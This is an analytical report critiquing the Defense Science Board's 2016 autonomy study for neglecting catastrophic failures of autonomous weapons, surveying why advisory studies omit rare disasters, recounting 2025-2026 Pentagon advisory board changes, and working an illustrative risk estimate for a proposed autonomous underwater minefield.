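The study has no general rule for when to stop a programme or withdraw a system, though a few passages set limits. In a plan for drones that support ground troops, the Board wrote that the drones could work without communications except "when lethal force is a factor". An assessor could test that limit by cutting the link. Recommendation 17, for an automated response to cyberattacks, is vaguer. Its developers would have to show "acceptable levels of unintended consequences", but the Board did not say what level is acceptable or who decides. The responses could include action against an attacker's command system, and the sensor network would extend into third parties' computers that the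 attacker was using without their owners' knowledge. If every possible response broke a rule, the software would flag the problem, and someone would find a workaround or request a waiver. The Board did not discuss the possibility that another government might see the response as an attack.

Recommendation 22 proposes a competition to predict social upheavals abroad, with a prize for the software that lists the widest range of possible futures. The Board could have proposed a similar prize for listing the ways an American weapon might fail.

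### Three passages worth reading closely

The Board wrote that "time from concept to initial fielding should be the primary performance metric". By this measure, a team that fields a drone after 18 months and 300 failure-free trials does better than one that takes 24 months and completes 3,000 failure-free trials. But by the rule of three, the first team's trials rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100, while the second team's rule out rates above 1 in 1,000.

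The passage is more reasonable in context. The Board had in mind the hurried search for defences against roadside bombs, where delay also kills people, and it wanted users to work with developers from the start, as Ding recommends. The metric appears only in the discussion leading to Recommendation 6, not in the recommendation itself. Still, a programme manager who took the sentence literally would have a reason to cut testing short. A safer metric would be the time until a system passes a fixed safety test.

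The Defense Science Board wrote that prominent scientists were trying to "promulgate the notion of dire consequences" from the rapid adoption of AI and autonomous robots. It cited a warning by Stephen Hawking, an open letter from AI researchers and a Harvard paper in favour of banning fully autonomous weapons. It worried that such statements could cause a backlash against non-lethal systems too. In Recommendation 10, it told officials to "anticipate cultural objections to the use of autonomy" with a communications plan and regular public engagement. It did not say whether any of the warnings were correct.

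Some of these objections are moral, and testing cannot settle them, but it can at least partly check a claim that a weapon will attack the wrong people. The Board treated both kinds of objection as cultural, which made it easy to respond to a technical warning with public relations. However, Recommendation 10 does ask each programme to be open about its safety systems and audit trails, which critics could then examine.

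The summary, the introduction and a covering letter all state, in nearly the same sentence, that the use of autonomy brings both benefits and potential perils. The conclusion refers instead to "the potential perils of autonomy in the hands of adversaries". Adopting autonomous weapons faster is a sensible answer to the danger that an enemy will have better ones, but it may worsen the danger that one's own will fail. The Board's chapter on trust shows that it knew about both dangers, but its conclusion includes only the one that supports its advice.

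### How commentators received the study in 2016

The Pentagon released the report in August 2016, and much of the coverage led with the call for faster adoption. Selinger (2016), in *Defense Science Board Calls For Faster Adoption Of Autonomy*, opened with the Board's call to field systems more quickly to stay ahead of adversaries. Inside Defense ran the headline *Defense Science Board sees tipping point autonomous technology*. C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) also began with wider adoption, but mentioned the need to guard against the weaknesses of connected systems.

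On the day of the study's release, Zenko, in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, called it "long-awaited" and praised the Board's record of policy advice since the late 1950s. Popular Science's *Pentagon Study Scrutinizes The Future Of Autonomous Robot War* opened with a scenario from the report in which smart mines blockade the sea and distinguish fishing boats from warships. It mocked the Board's "Imagine if…" questions as possibly the worst John Lennon cover ever made.

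Right after its criticism, the Federation of American Scientists credited the Board with requiring that people be able to tell whether a system is working reliably, and to act if it isn't. The criticism is hard to use because the Federation named no particular failure.

### How far the criticism is fair

The Federation's sentence is accurate. The Board named many causes of failure but did not examine how any of them could lead to mass death, the loss of a large part of a force, or a war. Its advice on red teams, records and testing would still make several kinds of catastrophe less likely, so it would be unfair to say that the Board ignored failure.

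The Board's charge partly excuses the omission, because Kendall had asked how to use autonomy more. The Board could also argue that it applied the same standard to both sides, since it did not quantify the benefits either. Members may have discussed worse outcomes in their closed sessions than they published, but officials who read the report can only act on what is in it.

Timing does little to excuse the omission. Scharre's paper came late, but the Patriot shootdowns, the F-22 failure and the flash crash of 2010 had all happened more than four years before the Board began its work. The omission matters more because the Board went beyond listing benefits and told the Pentagon to speed up, which implies that the gains outweigh the added risk. Readers can't check that judgement because the Board never described the largest part of the risk.

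### Questions for reading an advisory study

An assessment of what a study left out can start with its charge, because different sponsors ask for different things. In 2018, Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon had asked the Board to study counter-autonomy, including the threat to American forces. A reader should not expect a study with that charge to cover much about failures of America's own weapons. By contrast, the Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2023) for a task force on generative AI has "Security, Reliability, and Technological Advantage" in its title, so a reader could fairly complain if the resulting study barely covered reliability.

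The following questions apply to any study that recommends an autonomous weapon or decision-support system:

1. Did the sponsor ask whether to use the system, or only how to use it more?
2. When did the authors stop gathering information, and which accidents or tests since then would change their advice?
3. Who told them about past failures, and can a reader find that evidence in the text?
4. Do they discuss failures that happen without an enemy?
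5. For each serious failure, do they estimate how likely it is, how much harm one system could do, and how many systems could fail together?
6. Do they consider how another government might react to a malfunction?
7. Does any recommendation give a named office the money and time to look for the worst outcomes?
8. What test result would make them advise delay, withdrawal or cancellation?

A rough answer is often good enough. For the fifth question, "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 missions, based on judgement" is far more useful than no answer, because a reader can disagree with it. If the study does not answer a question, the assessor should ask the sponsor whether an answer exists elsewhere, such as in a classified annex or a separate safety review, and ask to see it before relying on the study.

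## Why studies of operational value pass over rare disasters

The Federation of American Scientists criticised a single study, which isn't enough to show that studies commonly omit rare disasters. Testing that broader claim requires comparing several studies and looking at who asked for them.

### How common the omission is

The Defense Science Board produced three of the seven studies below: its 2005 review of the Patriot, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), and the 2016 study. Scharre's paper and UNIDIR's also came out in 2016. CNA, a research organisation with close ties to the US Navy, published *AI and Autonomy in War* in 2018. The last study is the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018.

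| Study | Sponsor or publisher | Main question | Treatment of catastrophic failure | Accident that prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, 2005 | Pentagon | How did the Patriot perform in Iraq? | Causes of two fratricides | The 2003 shootdowns, at least in part |
| Defense Science Board, 2012 | Pentagon | How can the forces use autonomy more? | Mainly enemy attack, jamming and hacking | None named by its chairs |
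| Defense Science Board, 2016 | Pentagon | How can the forces use autonomy more? | Many causes of failure, but no catastrophe worked through | None |
| Scharre, 2016 | MacArthur Foundation | How does the risk differ from that of other weapons? | Central subject | None, but it draws on many |
| UNIDIR, 2016 | Canada, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands | How could these weapons cause accidents? | Central subject | None, but it draws on many |
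| CNA, 2018 | CNA | Are the common fears justified? | Common fears examined and judged a low risk | None |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Congress | How should the country advance AI for its security? | A chapter that covers unintended escalation | None |

These studies are not a random sample, since most are American, all have at least a public summary, and three come from one board. Searching for work on military AI and catastrophe also mostly turns up studies that discuss catastrophe.

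Only three of the seven studies focused mainly on increasing operational value, meaning military benefits such as speed, reach or fewer troops at risk: the Board's 2012 and 2016 studies and the commission's report. The Board's two studies contain little about catastrophic failure, while the commission's report covers it in part of a chapter. Two out of three is weak evidence that studies of operational value often neglect catastrophic failure. Even if the three were a random sample, the true share that neglect it could be from about 9 to 99 per cent.

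The table better supports the narrower claim that the studies that dealt most fully with catastrophe had different sponsors from the Board's studies of value. An official who reads only what the Pentagon commissioned may therefore never see the two weighed against each other. Only the 2005 review, of the seven, started from an accident. But the shootdowns it examined killed too few people to count as mass death by most people's standards, so even that review was not a study of catastrophe.

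### What the sponsor asks for

Advisory panels mostly answer the question they are given. In 2012 the Pentagon's acquisition chief asked for new opportunities to use autonomy "more aggressively", and in 2016 his successor asked what stood in the way of greater use. Scharre's paper, by contrast, focuses on risk because he set out to examine how the risk of autonomous weapons differs from that of other weapons.

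The best evidence for this explanation is Scharre's part in these studies. He briefed the Defense Science Board about a year before publishing his paper, and he spoke about flash wars at UNIDIR's expert meeting in April 2016. The Board had access to much the same expertise as UNIDIR but was answering a different question. However, his ideas may have developed after the briefing.

The sponsor's question can't fully explain why these studies pass over rare disasters. The 2012 task force was also told to "anticipate vulnerabilities", but in its report of about 125 pages, the two sections with "vulnerabilities" in their titles begin on the same page, and the recommendations start on the next. The National Security Commission on AI discussed escalation even though Congress had asked it how to advance AI.

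A cleaner test would give two similar panels the same evidence and ask only one of them about the worst outcomes. If both left those outcomes out, the sponsor's question would not be the cause. Until someone tries this, sponsors could take the simple precaution of adding a sentence to the charge that requires the panel to describe, for each system it recommends, the worst failure it considers plausible.

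### Benefits leave data and rare disasters don't

In 2016, planning a day's air attacks took 12 hours and up to 50 people. The Defense Science Board proposed spending $25 million a year on software that would do it in one hour. Every trial of such software measures the benefit. If the software also produced a disastrous plan once in 100,000 uses, 20 trials would have a 0.02 per cent chance of revealing such a plan.

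The 59 members of the 2016 study were unlikely to have seen a rare failure themselves. If each had watched 100 different missions by a weapon that fails once in 100,000 missions, there would still be a 94 per cent chance that none of them had seen it fail.

Missing data is a poor reason to leave a risk out of a study, even if it makes the risk uncertain. The Board also found the value of autonomy hard to quantify, but still reached a firm conclusion. If a lack of data were the main cause of the omission, studies would probably cover at least the well-documented failures, yet the 2016 study left out even the Patriot shootdowns.

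Testers can also produce some failures on purpose. The Board proposed a six-year, $60 million competition in which some teams would attack the software of autonomous vehicles and others would defend it. Prizes for defenders would be ten times as large as those for attackers, since defending is harder. That makes sense if the aim is to develop better defences, but a competition to find the worst failures would probably pay the attackers more.

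### How organisations treat near misses

Near misses could supply some of the missing data, but people often read them as successes. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants judged the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same decisions in each version, but participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In a second exercise, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed took the risk more often.

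Becoming less cautious after a near miss is partly reasonable, because surviving a storm is some evidence that storms are survivable. But the wording of a report also affects how cautious people are. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more cautious when a near miss looked like a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when it looked like one they had avoided. A report that a drone "released its target after four seconds" is therefore likely to prompt less caution than a report that it "selected a friendly vessel and was four seconds from firing."

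NASA's space shuttle is the classic case outside the laboratory. Engineers had found damage to the seals of its booster rockets after several flights, but each shuttle came home, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA staff gradually came to accept the damage as normal. In January 1986 a seal failed and *Challenger* broke up, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the investigating commission, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so a panel that had heard only from the managers would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than a thousand.

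UNIDIR reproduces Scott Sagan's comparison of the two main theories of accidents. High-reliability researchers think that organisations can learn by trial and error, aided by simulations. Normal-accident theorists reply that people deny responsibility, report incidents badly and rewrite the history. They add that organisations cannot train for operations that are unimaginable, very dangerous or politically unpalatable. An advisory panel may also have trouble addressing such subjects, since a paragraph on how an American weapon could start a war is unpalatable to the officials who commissioned the study.

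This research explains how competent people could leave out rare disasters in good faith, but none of it examined advisory panels. Members of the 2016 study also heard from the Pentagon's director of operational testing, whose job is to find faults, so they did not rely only on enthusiasts. The explanation would look weaker if panels that included accident investigators left out rare disasters just as much.

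### Failure as a problem of trust

In 2012, the Defense Science Board counted operators' lack of trust among the main barriers to wider use of uncrewed systems. It blamed "misperceptions" about autonomy in the first heading of its report's summary, and it recommended training explicitly meant to build trust.

Crews can trust a weapon that is not safe enough. They will come to trust one that works 9,999 times in 10,000, and their trust will be justified on nearly every mission. But an assessor cannot learn from that trust what happens when the weapon fails. A programme that aims to build trust can succeed by changing crews' attitudes without changing the weapon.

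The 2016 Board was more careful, since it wanted systems that deserve trust. Pursuing that goal seriously would prevent some disasters, so using the word "trust" does not by itself make a study neglect them. A study could use the word throughout and still set a limit on the rate and size of failures. Several studies that did so would be good evidence against this explanation.

### Delay as the main danger

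The 2016 Board and the Pentagon's acquisition chief both argued that rivals were moving fast. When rivals are the concern, delay is easier to picture than a disaster that might never happen, because delay shows up on a schedule.

The argument may be correct. A force that arrives with too few drones, or with last year's software, can lose many people without any malfunction. But anyone who relies on this argument should estimate the harm from delay. If 3,000 more trials would take ten months, a study could estimate what an enemy could gain in that time and compare it with the harm the trials might prevent.

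Rivalry can't be the main cause of the omission, because the Board also paid little attention to catastrophe in 2012, when rivalry was less prominent in its argument. The 2012 study's chairs wrote that most experience with uncrewed systems had come in "benign threat environments", where nobody challenged American control of the air. They worried that adversaries' autonomous systems might surprise the United States, but put more weight on poor design, weak coordination and a lack of training. They also complained that the Pentagon had rushed systems to war without enough support, which is an argument for going more slowly.

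### Leaving safety to another office

A panel studying the value of autonomy might reasonably assume that someone else checks whether weapons are safe. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017), by a retired colonel who analysed autonomy for the Joint Staff, describes how joint reviewers assess and endorse weapons for safety, whether the weapons are crewed, semi-autonomous or autonomous. The 2016 Board likewise recommended that the Pentagon's testers handle much of the problem.

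This division of labour works for many faults, but less well for dangers that no single office is responsible for. Reviewers who examine one weapon at a time may not consider a thousand copies failing together, or a rival's drones reacting to them. A safety office also normally receives a weapon after the decision to build it, while an advisory study can influence that decision.

The other office also needs enough staff. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the office that oversees the services' testing by about half. A former senior official said this is not a problem in itself, because the services do the first tests and care more about the safety of their own people than a Pentagon office would. The official also thought the leadership was right to cut duplication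 but was "probably implementing it in the dumbest way possible". The argument about safety is plausible for software that might kill its users, but it is less reassuring about harm to foreign civilians or an incident that starts a war, where the service's own people may not be the first to suffer.

The 2016 study named offices but reported no findings about worst cases. A study that omitted disasters because another office was handling them would probably name that office and summarise its findings.

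### Members with ties to industry

Employees of defence and technology companies served on the 2016 study, and people with ties to such companies continue to serve on other boards. Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm holds stakes in Pentagon contractors, joined the Defense Policy Board, according to TAG24's *Hegseth launches revamped Defense Policy Board after firing original members*. *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* (Smith, 2026) lists the missile maker RTX among the organisations represented on the Air Force's science board.

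An advisory board member with shares in a drone company would gain from a report that urges the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) to buy more drones. The usual rules only partly address this. The department's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026), which governs the successor to the Defense Science Board, bars members from work on individual procurements. But advice to buy more of a class of weapon can benefit a company without mentioning any contract.

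There is no evidence that a member's financial interests shaped any sentence of the 2012 or 2016 studies. People from industry and the weapons laboratories also know how systems fail. James Gosler, who served on the old board and is a member of the new one, founded a programme at Sandia National Laboratories to look for vulnerabilities (Edwards, 2026, *Mitch Nikolich, James Gosler Join DOW Science, Technology & Innovation Board*). The National Security Commission on AI is the strongest counterexample. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, yet its report was the one study of operational value that discussed escalation. Funding can also influence studies of risk, since a foundation or government that worries about autonomous weapons will tend to pay for papers about their dangers.

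### Secret analysis

The worst cases may be in documents that the public can't see. Officials have good reason to publish an American weapon's benefits and withhold its failures, because an enemy would learn more from the failures. That alone could make a public study look weighted toward benefits.

The new board's first meeting, held over three days in May 2026, was closed to the public. The board met to discuss whether a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific, should join the Pentagon's list of major test ranges. According to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), the classified material was so intertwined with the rest that the board could not discuss them separately. A reader of the notice can't tell how much of the discussion had to be secret.

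Secret work can be partly disclosed, as the public summary of the 2005 Patriot review shows. An unclassified study could at least state that a secret analysis of worst cases exists, who wrote it and when. An official with clearance could easily check the files to confirm that the analysis exists.

### Science fiction and campaigns for a ban

Scharre writes that people bring two intuitions to autonomous systems, one of reliable precision and one of robots running amok. He grants that dystopian stories feed the second, but he also traces it to everyday experience with machines that do exactly what they were told, such as an alarm clock mistakenly set for the evening instead of the morning.

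A panel of engineers and generals may avoid disaster scenarios because such scenarios sound like film plots or arguments for a ban. The 2016 Board's references to "dire consequences" and "cultural objections" fit this explanation. EFF, an American digital-rights group, has warned that military AI systems could fail catastrophically when they interact, in ways that are impossible to model. An official who sees EFF as a campaign group may discount the warning without examining it.

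Doubts about such scenarios can also be well founded. CNA compared common fears about military AI with how forces use weapons. It concluded that the fears either went beyond what the technology could do or left out the larger process in which a weapon is used, and that the feared problems posed a low risk of civilian casualties and fratricide. This conclusion covers only the fears that CNA examined. In another report, CNA (2017) warned that American forces struggle to make their systems work together, that this raises the risk of fratricide and civilian casualties, and that the problem could be worse for autonomous systems.

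The 2016 study left out the Patriot shootdowns and the F-22s' navigation failure. These failures are mundane, well documented and hard to mistake for science fiction, so embarrassment about the genre doesn't explain their omission, though it would explain why a panel left out a robot uprising.

### What became of the Defense Science Board

The Board that wrote these studies no longer exists. In March 2025 the Pentagon began a 45-day review of its advisory committees. Under the instructions in the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025), each committee's sponsor had to explain on one page how its advice had benefited the country and how it fitted the president's goals and the secretary's priorities, one of which was "restoring the warrior ethos". Most committees had to stop work during the review.

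On 23 April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed all members of the committees under review, saying the department needed "fresh thinking". The order spared boards whose members the president or Congress appoints (Maher 2025, *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members*). The removals came after a former Hegseth aide criticised the Defense Policy Board in an interview with Tucker Carlson (The Intercept 2025). The timing suggests the criticism may have played a part, but the review was already under way.

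Defense secretaries from both parties have now emptied the Pentagon's advisory boards. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon chief purges defense boards; Trump loyalists out* (2021) describes an earlier case, in which President Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, told hundreds of board members to resign. He mainly targeted people the previous administration had appointed in its last weeks, after it had removed some long-serving members.

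In January 2026 Hegseth merged the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) attributes delays to "indecisive overlapping groups" and says the merger will bring speed and clarity. Pentagon leaders had created the Innovation Board in 2016 to bring in ideas from business. It had held public meetings and drafted the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Washington Technology reports that the department's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention those principles.

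### What the merger means for independent advice

Much now depends on Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who directs the new board's topics. According to the Department of War's *Membership Balance Plan* (2026), he also nominates new members for its subcommittees. The board's advice goes to the secretary through him, and he typically signs and distributes the final reports (Science, Technology and Innovation Board, *Meetings*). The January reorganisation also gave him oversight of several offices that promote and buy AI for the Pentagon. A report of a serious danger in their plans would therefore pass through the official responsible for those plans.

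The full board does vote on each report, and the arrangement is not entirely new. The old Board reported at the same level, according to Aerospace America, and an acquisition chief commissioned both of its autonomy studies. Will Roper, a former member of the Innovation Board, told the magazine that such boards can have a huge impact or be "a complete nothing burger", depending on the members' effort and on whether Pentagon leaders welcome advice. A Senate bill that would write the new board into law had stalled when the magazine reported on it. Such a law would make the board harder to abolish but would not by itself protect a member who displeased the secretary.

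The charter makes appointments renewable every year, which gives members a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, though nobody has shown that any member has done so. It also forbids subcommittees to report directly to the department. A subcommittee that discovered an urgent danger would have to take it to the full board first, which could take weeks or months because the board meets four to eight times a year.

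The Pentagon still acknowledges the need for outside review. It announced a Homeland Defense Board in September 2026, and according to the board's founding documents, internal staff and contracted studies cannot provide independent external peer review. But the secretary will chair the board, as Military Times' *Hegseth to chair Pentagon's new Homeland Defense advisory board* (2026) reports, so it can hardly give him independent advice.

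Losing the old Board's experience may matter less for rare disasters than expected, since the Board did not always use what it knew. Its 2016 study made no use of its own review of the Patriot. A bigger obstacle is the new board's charter, which limits it to written tasks from the secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary. The first task concerned the Kwajalein test site. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* describes another, from October 2026, on how to bring commercial AI onto secret networks and organise software development. That task covers security approvals and the management of AI models, but it is mainly about adoption. A study of how autonomous weapons could fail catastrophically would need a written request from one of those three officials.

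## Weighing failure against value: the underwater minefield proposed in 2016

One of the ten projects in the 2016 study was a minefield of armed underwater drones that would choose their own targets. Popular Science noted that this was the only recommendation to specifically address a machine making a deadly decision, although the next one covers aircraft that could eventually carry out strikes. The Board described what the minefield could achieve but did not weigh this against what it could destroy by mistake. An assessor could have made a rough first estimate with simple arithmetic.

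### Project 7 and Recommendation 18

For Project 7, the Defense Science Board imagined an underwater drone nearly 100 feet long that travels from a distant shore or ship to an enemy's waters and releases smaller drones or torpedoes, each carrying explosives and software that recognises ships. These act as mobile mines. The Board expected them to close a strait or harbour entrance, and to keep enemy warships from returning to port for supplies, without putting American crews at risk.

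Recommendation 18 asks the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to try this in an experiment costing $60 million over three years:

1. Uncrewed boats on the surface show that they can find warships by their sound and radio emissions, home in on them, and work together to control a narrow passage.
2. If the first phase goes well enough, underwater vehicles do the same, and the Navy shows that it can command them under water.
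3. A large drone carries the vehicles to a test range and releases them. They look for a target ship, approach it and set off a dummy charge.

Each vehicle would compare what it sensed with a database of signatures, the sounds and signals typical of particular ships. Ideally, the vehicles would also move to fill gaps in the field after some had exploded. The Board conceded that this would be hard with so little communication.

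The Board also acknowledged that commercial underwater drones were generally too slow to chase a ship and could carry at most a few hundred pounds of explosive, compared with 1,350 pounds in the Navy's MK65 mine. They might have to wait for a ship to pass overhead and then disable it rather than sink it. The Board treated this as a limitation, but a smaller charge would also do less harm to a ship attacked by mistake.

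### Activation, recall and neutral ships

The Defense Science Board described two ways to activate the field. The Navy could send a message to the large drone, so that the smaller vehicles would be live as soon as it released them, or the smaller vehicles could wait passively until a message reached them directly. To keep the field secret, the Navy could hide the message in sounds resembling local ships or sea animals.

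The project text does not mention a way to recall the vehicles or switch them off. The large drone could relay messages for "limited minefield control", but the Board did not say which commands it could relay. It raised recovery only when asking how important it would be to get valuable equipment back. These omissions fit poorly with the Board's own chapter on trust, which calls for people to be able to stop an autonomous system in time. The same chapter quotes a Pentagon legal manual on the benefits to civilians of munitions that deactivate themselves, but the Board did not ask for a timer in Project 7.

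The Board also does not mention neutral ships in the project text. It wrote that the vehicles would monitor ships in the area, "some of which would be targets", which implies that others would not be. In the introduction it had mentioned distinguishing fishing vessels from warships, but it set no limit for the experiment on how often the software could confuse them. The omission is odd because the Board had written, in a mine-clearing plan two projects earlier, that sea mines threaten civilian as well as military shipping. That plan keeps an operator in control of destroying a mine, but Project 7 has no such requirement for destroying a ship.

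As War on the Rocks explains, a 1907 Hague convention requires those who lay anchored contact mines to take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless after a limited time. If they can no longer watch the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. The convention was written for mines that explode on contact, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers drones that recognise their targets. The precautions make sense either way, but announcing the danger zones is difficult when the field is secret. If the vehicles have moved to fill gaps, even the navy that laid them may not know where the danger zones are.

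### How the minefield could fail

In the smallest failure, the minefield attacks one neutral ship. Some merchant ships may sound like warships because they have similar engines. Ships also behave differently in a crisis. According to Shafaq News' *Iran* (2026), Iran's navy reported in November that a tanker had hit a mine east of the Strait of Hormuz after switching off its navigation systems. A merchant ship that switches off these systems to avoid attack also removes a clue that software could use to recognise it as harmless.

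An enemy could cause the same mistake on purpose. Just before describing the minefield, the Defense Science Board suggested using small underwater drones as decoys that give off false sounds and radio signals. An enemy could deploy similar decoys to use up the mines, or place one beside a neutral ship.

All the vehicles would use the same database, so one wrong entry could cause a common-cause failure across the whole field. If the entry made a class of ferry look like a class of frigate, the field could sink or disable ferries until the vehicles ran out or somebody stopped the traffic. If it concerned an American class of ship, the result would be fratricide, and a fleet might be unable to use a strait that its own side had mined. The activation message is another shared weakness. The receivers could miss it, leaving the strait open while commanders believe it is closed, or mistake another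 sound for it and activate the whole field too early.

Chatham House, a London think tank, explains that a navy that lays a drifting mine typically has no control over where currents and weather take it. The operator of a motorized drone could similarly lose control over where it goes if its navigation system failed.

The worst failure is an unexplained sinking that starts or widens a war. The explosion would probably destroy the vehicle and its records. With so little communication, the navy responsible might not know that its mine had fired, and could deny involvement in good faith. Being unable to recall the minefield during a ceasefire would be just as dangerous.

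The disputes in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell what hit a ship, although nobody has suggested that autonomous mines were involved. Arab News' *Iran says oil tanker hit mine and caught fire* reports that Iran has often blamed mines for ship fires there, while the United States has claimed that all the mines are gone. In August, Iranian state media announced a mine strike during a pause in the fighting. President Trump had recently threatened to attack infrastructure in Iran for every ship attacked, according to The Maritime Executive's *As Diplomacy Picks Up, Iran Claims Mine Strike on Ship*, and it was unclear whether hitting an old mine would count as an attack. American officials indicated that strikes remained on hold for diplomacy. A disputed explosion therefore need not restart a war, but a threat like Trump's makes it easier for one to do so.

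### Estimating wrongful attacks

All the numbers in this assessment are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 ships pass through the field in a month, 20 of them hostile warships. The software attacks 90 per cent of the warships, and wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 of the other 980 ships. The expected number of wrongful attacks is then

980 × 0.001 = 0.98,

or about one a month, against 18 attacks on warships.

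The ratio of correct to wrong attacks gets worse if the minefield succeeds. Once the enemy has lost a few ships, it may keep the rest in port. If only one warship a month tries to pass, the field will make 0.9 correct attacks a month and still about one wrong one, so more than half of its attacks will hit the wrong ship. The field may still be useful because it keeps the enemy in port, but commanders should expect the share of wrong attacks to rise the longer they leave it in place.

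The error rate must cover a ship's whole journey through the field. If a ship passes five vehicles and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking it by mistake, the chance that at least one attacks is about 1 in 200. If all five share the same error, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000, but all five may attack the same ship.

This mistake is unusually easy to test for, because unarmed copies of the mines could lie in a busy strait and record which ships they would have attacked. If traffic is the same in the test as in deployment, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the field makes fewer than one wrongful attack a month after three months without an error. Showing that it makes fewer than one a year would take three years without an error, or under four months if the testers used ten similar straits at once.

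The tests would have to include some real warships, since software that never attacks anything would otherwise pass. Repeated crossings by the same few ferries would also provide less evidence than as many crossings by different ships, and peacetime traffic would not show how the software handles ships that have gone silent. Even so, the first phase of Recommendation 18, which tests only whether the boats can find warships, could have included such a trial.

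### Setting expected loss against expected benefit

An assessor needs a common unit to compare benefit and loss. Using dollars is convenient but uncomfortable, because it puts a price on lives. The assessor can do the same calculation in lives instead, if they can estimate how many the minefield would save.

The loss should include more than the ship and its crew. IIHL's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022) defines collateral damage to include harm to the natural environment as well as to civilians and their property, so an attack on an oil tanker should count as a greater loss than one on an empty cargo ship.

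Suppose a wrongful attack costs $200 million on average, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting or widening a war that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss per wrongful attack is

$0.2 billion + ($1,000 billion ÷ 1,000) = $1.2 billion.

Suppose also that there is a 1 in 100 chance of a field-wide fault that causes ten more wrongful attacks. This raises the expected number of wrongful attacks by 0.1, to 1.08, and brings the expected loss to about $1.3 billion. If using the minefield to close the strait for a month is worth $2 billion more than the next-best method, its expected net advantage is about $700 million.

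The result is sensitive to its inputs. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the expected loss to equal the benefit.

| Input | Assumed value | Value at which the answer flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ships passing in a month | 1,000 | About 1,600 |
| Other ships wrongly attacked | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 625 |
| Chance of a field-wide fault | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 15 |
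| Direct loss per wrongful attack | $200 million | About $850 million |
| Chance that a wrongful attack starts or widens a war | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 600 |
| Benefit of a month's use | $2 billion | About $1.3 billion |

The expected loss depends little on the share of hostile ships. If 20 per cent were hostile instead of 2, there would still be 800 non-hostile ships, and the expected loss would fall only to about $1.1 billion.

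The estimated chance of war matters most, because war accounts for more than four-fifths of the expected loss and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the total expected loss drops to about $300 million and the minefield looks worthwhile. If it is 1 in 100, the loss rises to about $11 billion, and the software's error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for the minefield to break even. Because trials can measure the error rate but not the chance of war, an assessor can respond to the uncertainty about war by demanding a lower error rate.

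A government might also reject a deployment with a positive expected value. On the original assumptions, about 929 deployments in 930 would not lead to a war and would produce an average benefit of nearly $1.8 billion, but the other one would be a catastrophe. Officials who judged the weapon by its first dozen uses would almost certainly call it a success.

### When a closer examination is worth its cost

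A closer examination pays for itself if

cost of examination < chance of finding and fixing the fault × loss avoided.

For the field-wide fault, suppose a red team and a check of the signature database would cost $6 million, a tenth of the project's budget. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the fault exists and a 1 in 2 chance that the team finds it and the developers fix it, the examination has a 1 in 200 chance of preventing ten wrongful attacks. At $1.2 billion each, those attacks would cost $12 billion, so the examination would save $60 million on average, ten times its cost.

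This estimate assumes that the Navy will use the minefield. Recommendation 18 proposed only an experiment with dummy charges, and many experiments never lead to weapons. If the chance of use is 1 in 5, the expected saving falls to $12 million.

| Change to the assumptions | Expected saving | Does a $6 million examination pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a 1 in 5 chance of use | $12 million | Yes |
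| Chance of use falls to 1 in 20 | $3 million | No |
| The team finds and fixes 1 fault in 10 | $2.4 million | No |
| Wrongful attacks never lead to war | $2 million | No |
| Chance of war per wrongful attack rises to 1 in 100 | About $100 million | Yes |
| The field stops after two attacks until someone renews its authority | $2.4 million | No |

As the last row shows, the cap reduces the wrongful attacks caused by a field-wide fault from ten to two, whether or not anyone has found the fault. A limit like this can provide much of the protection of an expensive examination at a lower cost. But an enemy who knew about the cap could use it up by sending two old ships through first, and renewing the authority to attack requires the communication that the design tries to avoid. The Navy would have to decide whether the added safety is worth a weaker minefield.

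Since most experiments don't lead to deployment, it makes sense to examine them in stages. Before the first phase, a few analysts could spend some weeks listing the worst possible failures and checking whether the design has a timer and a recall command. The $6 million study could wait until the Navy is seriously considering live weapons. It is reasonable to excuse the Board for not carrying out the larger study, but it should have included the smaller one in its recommendation.

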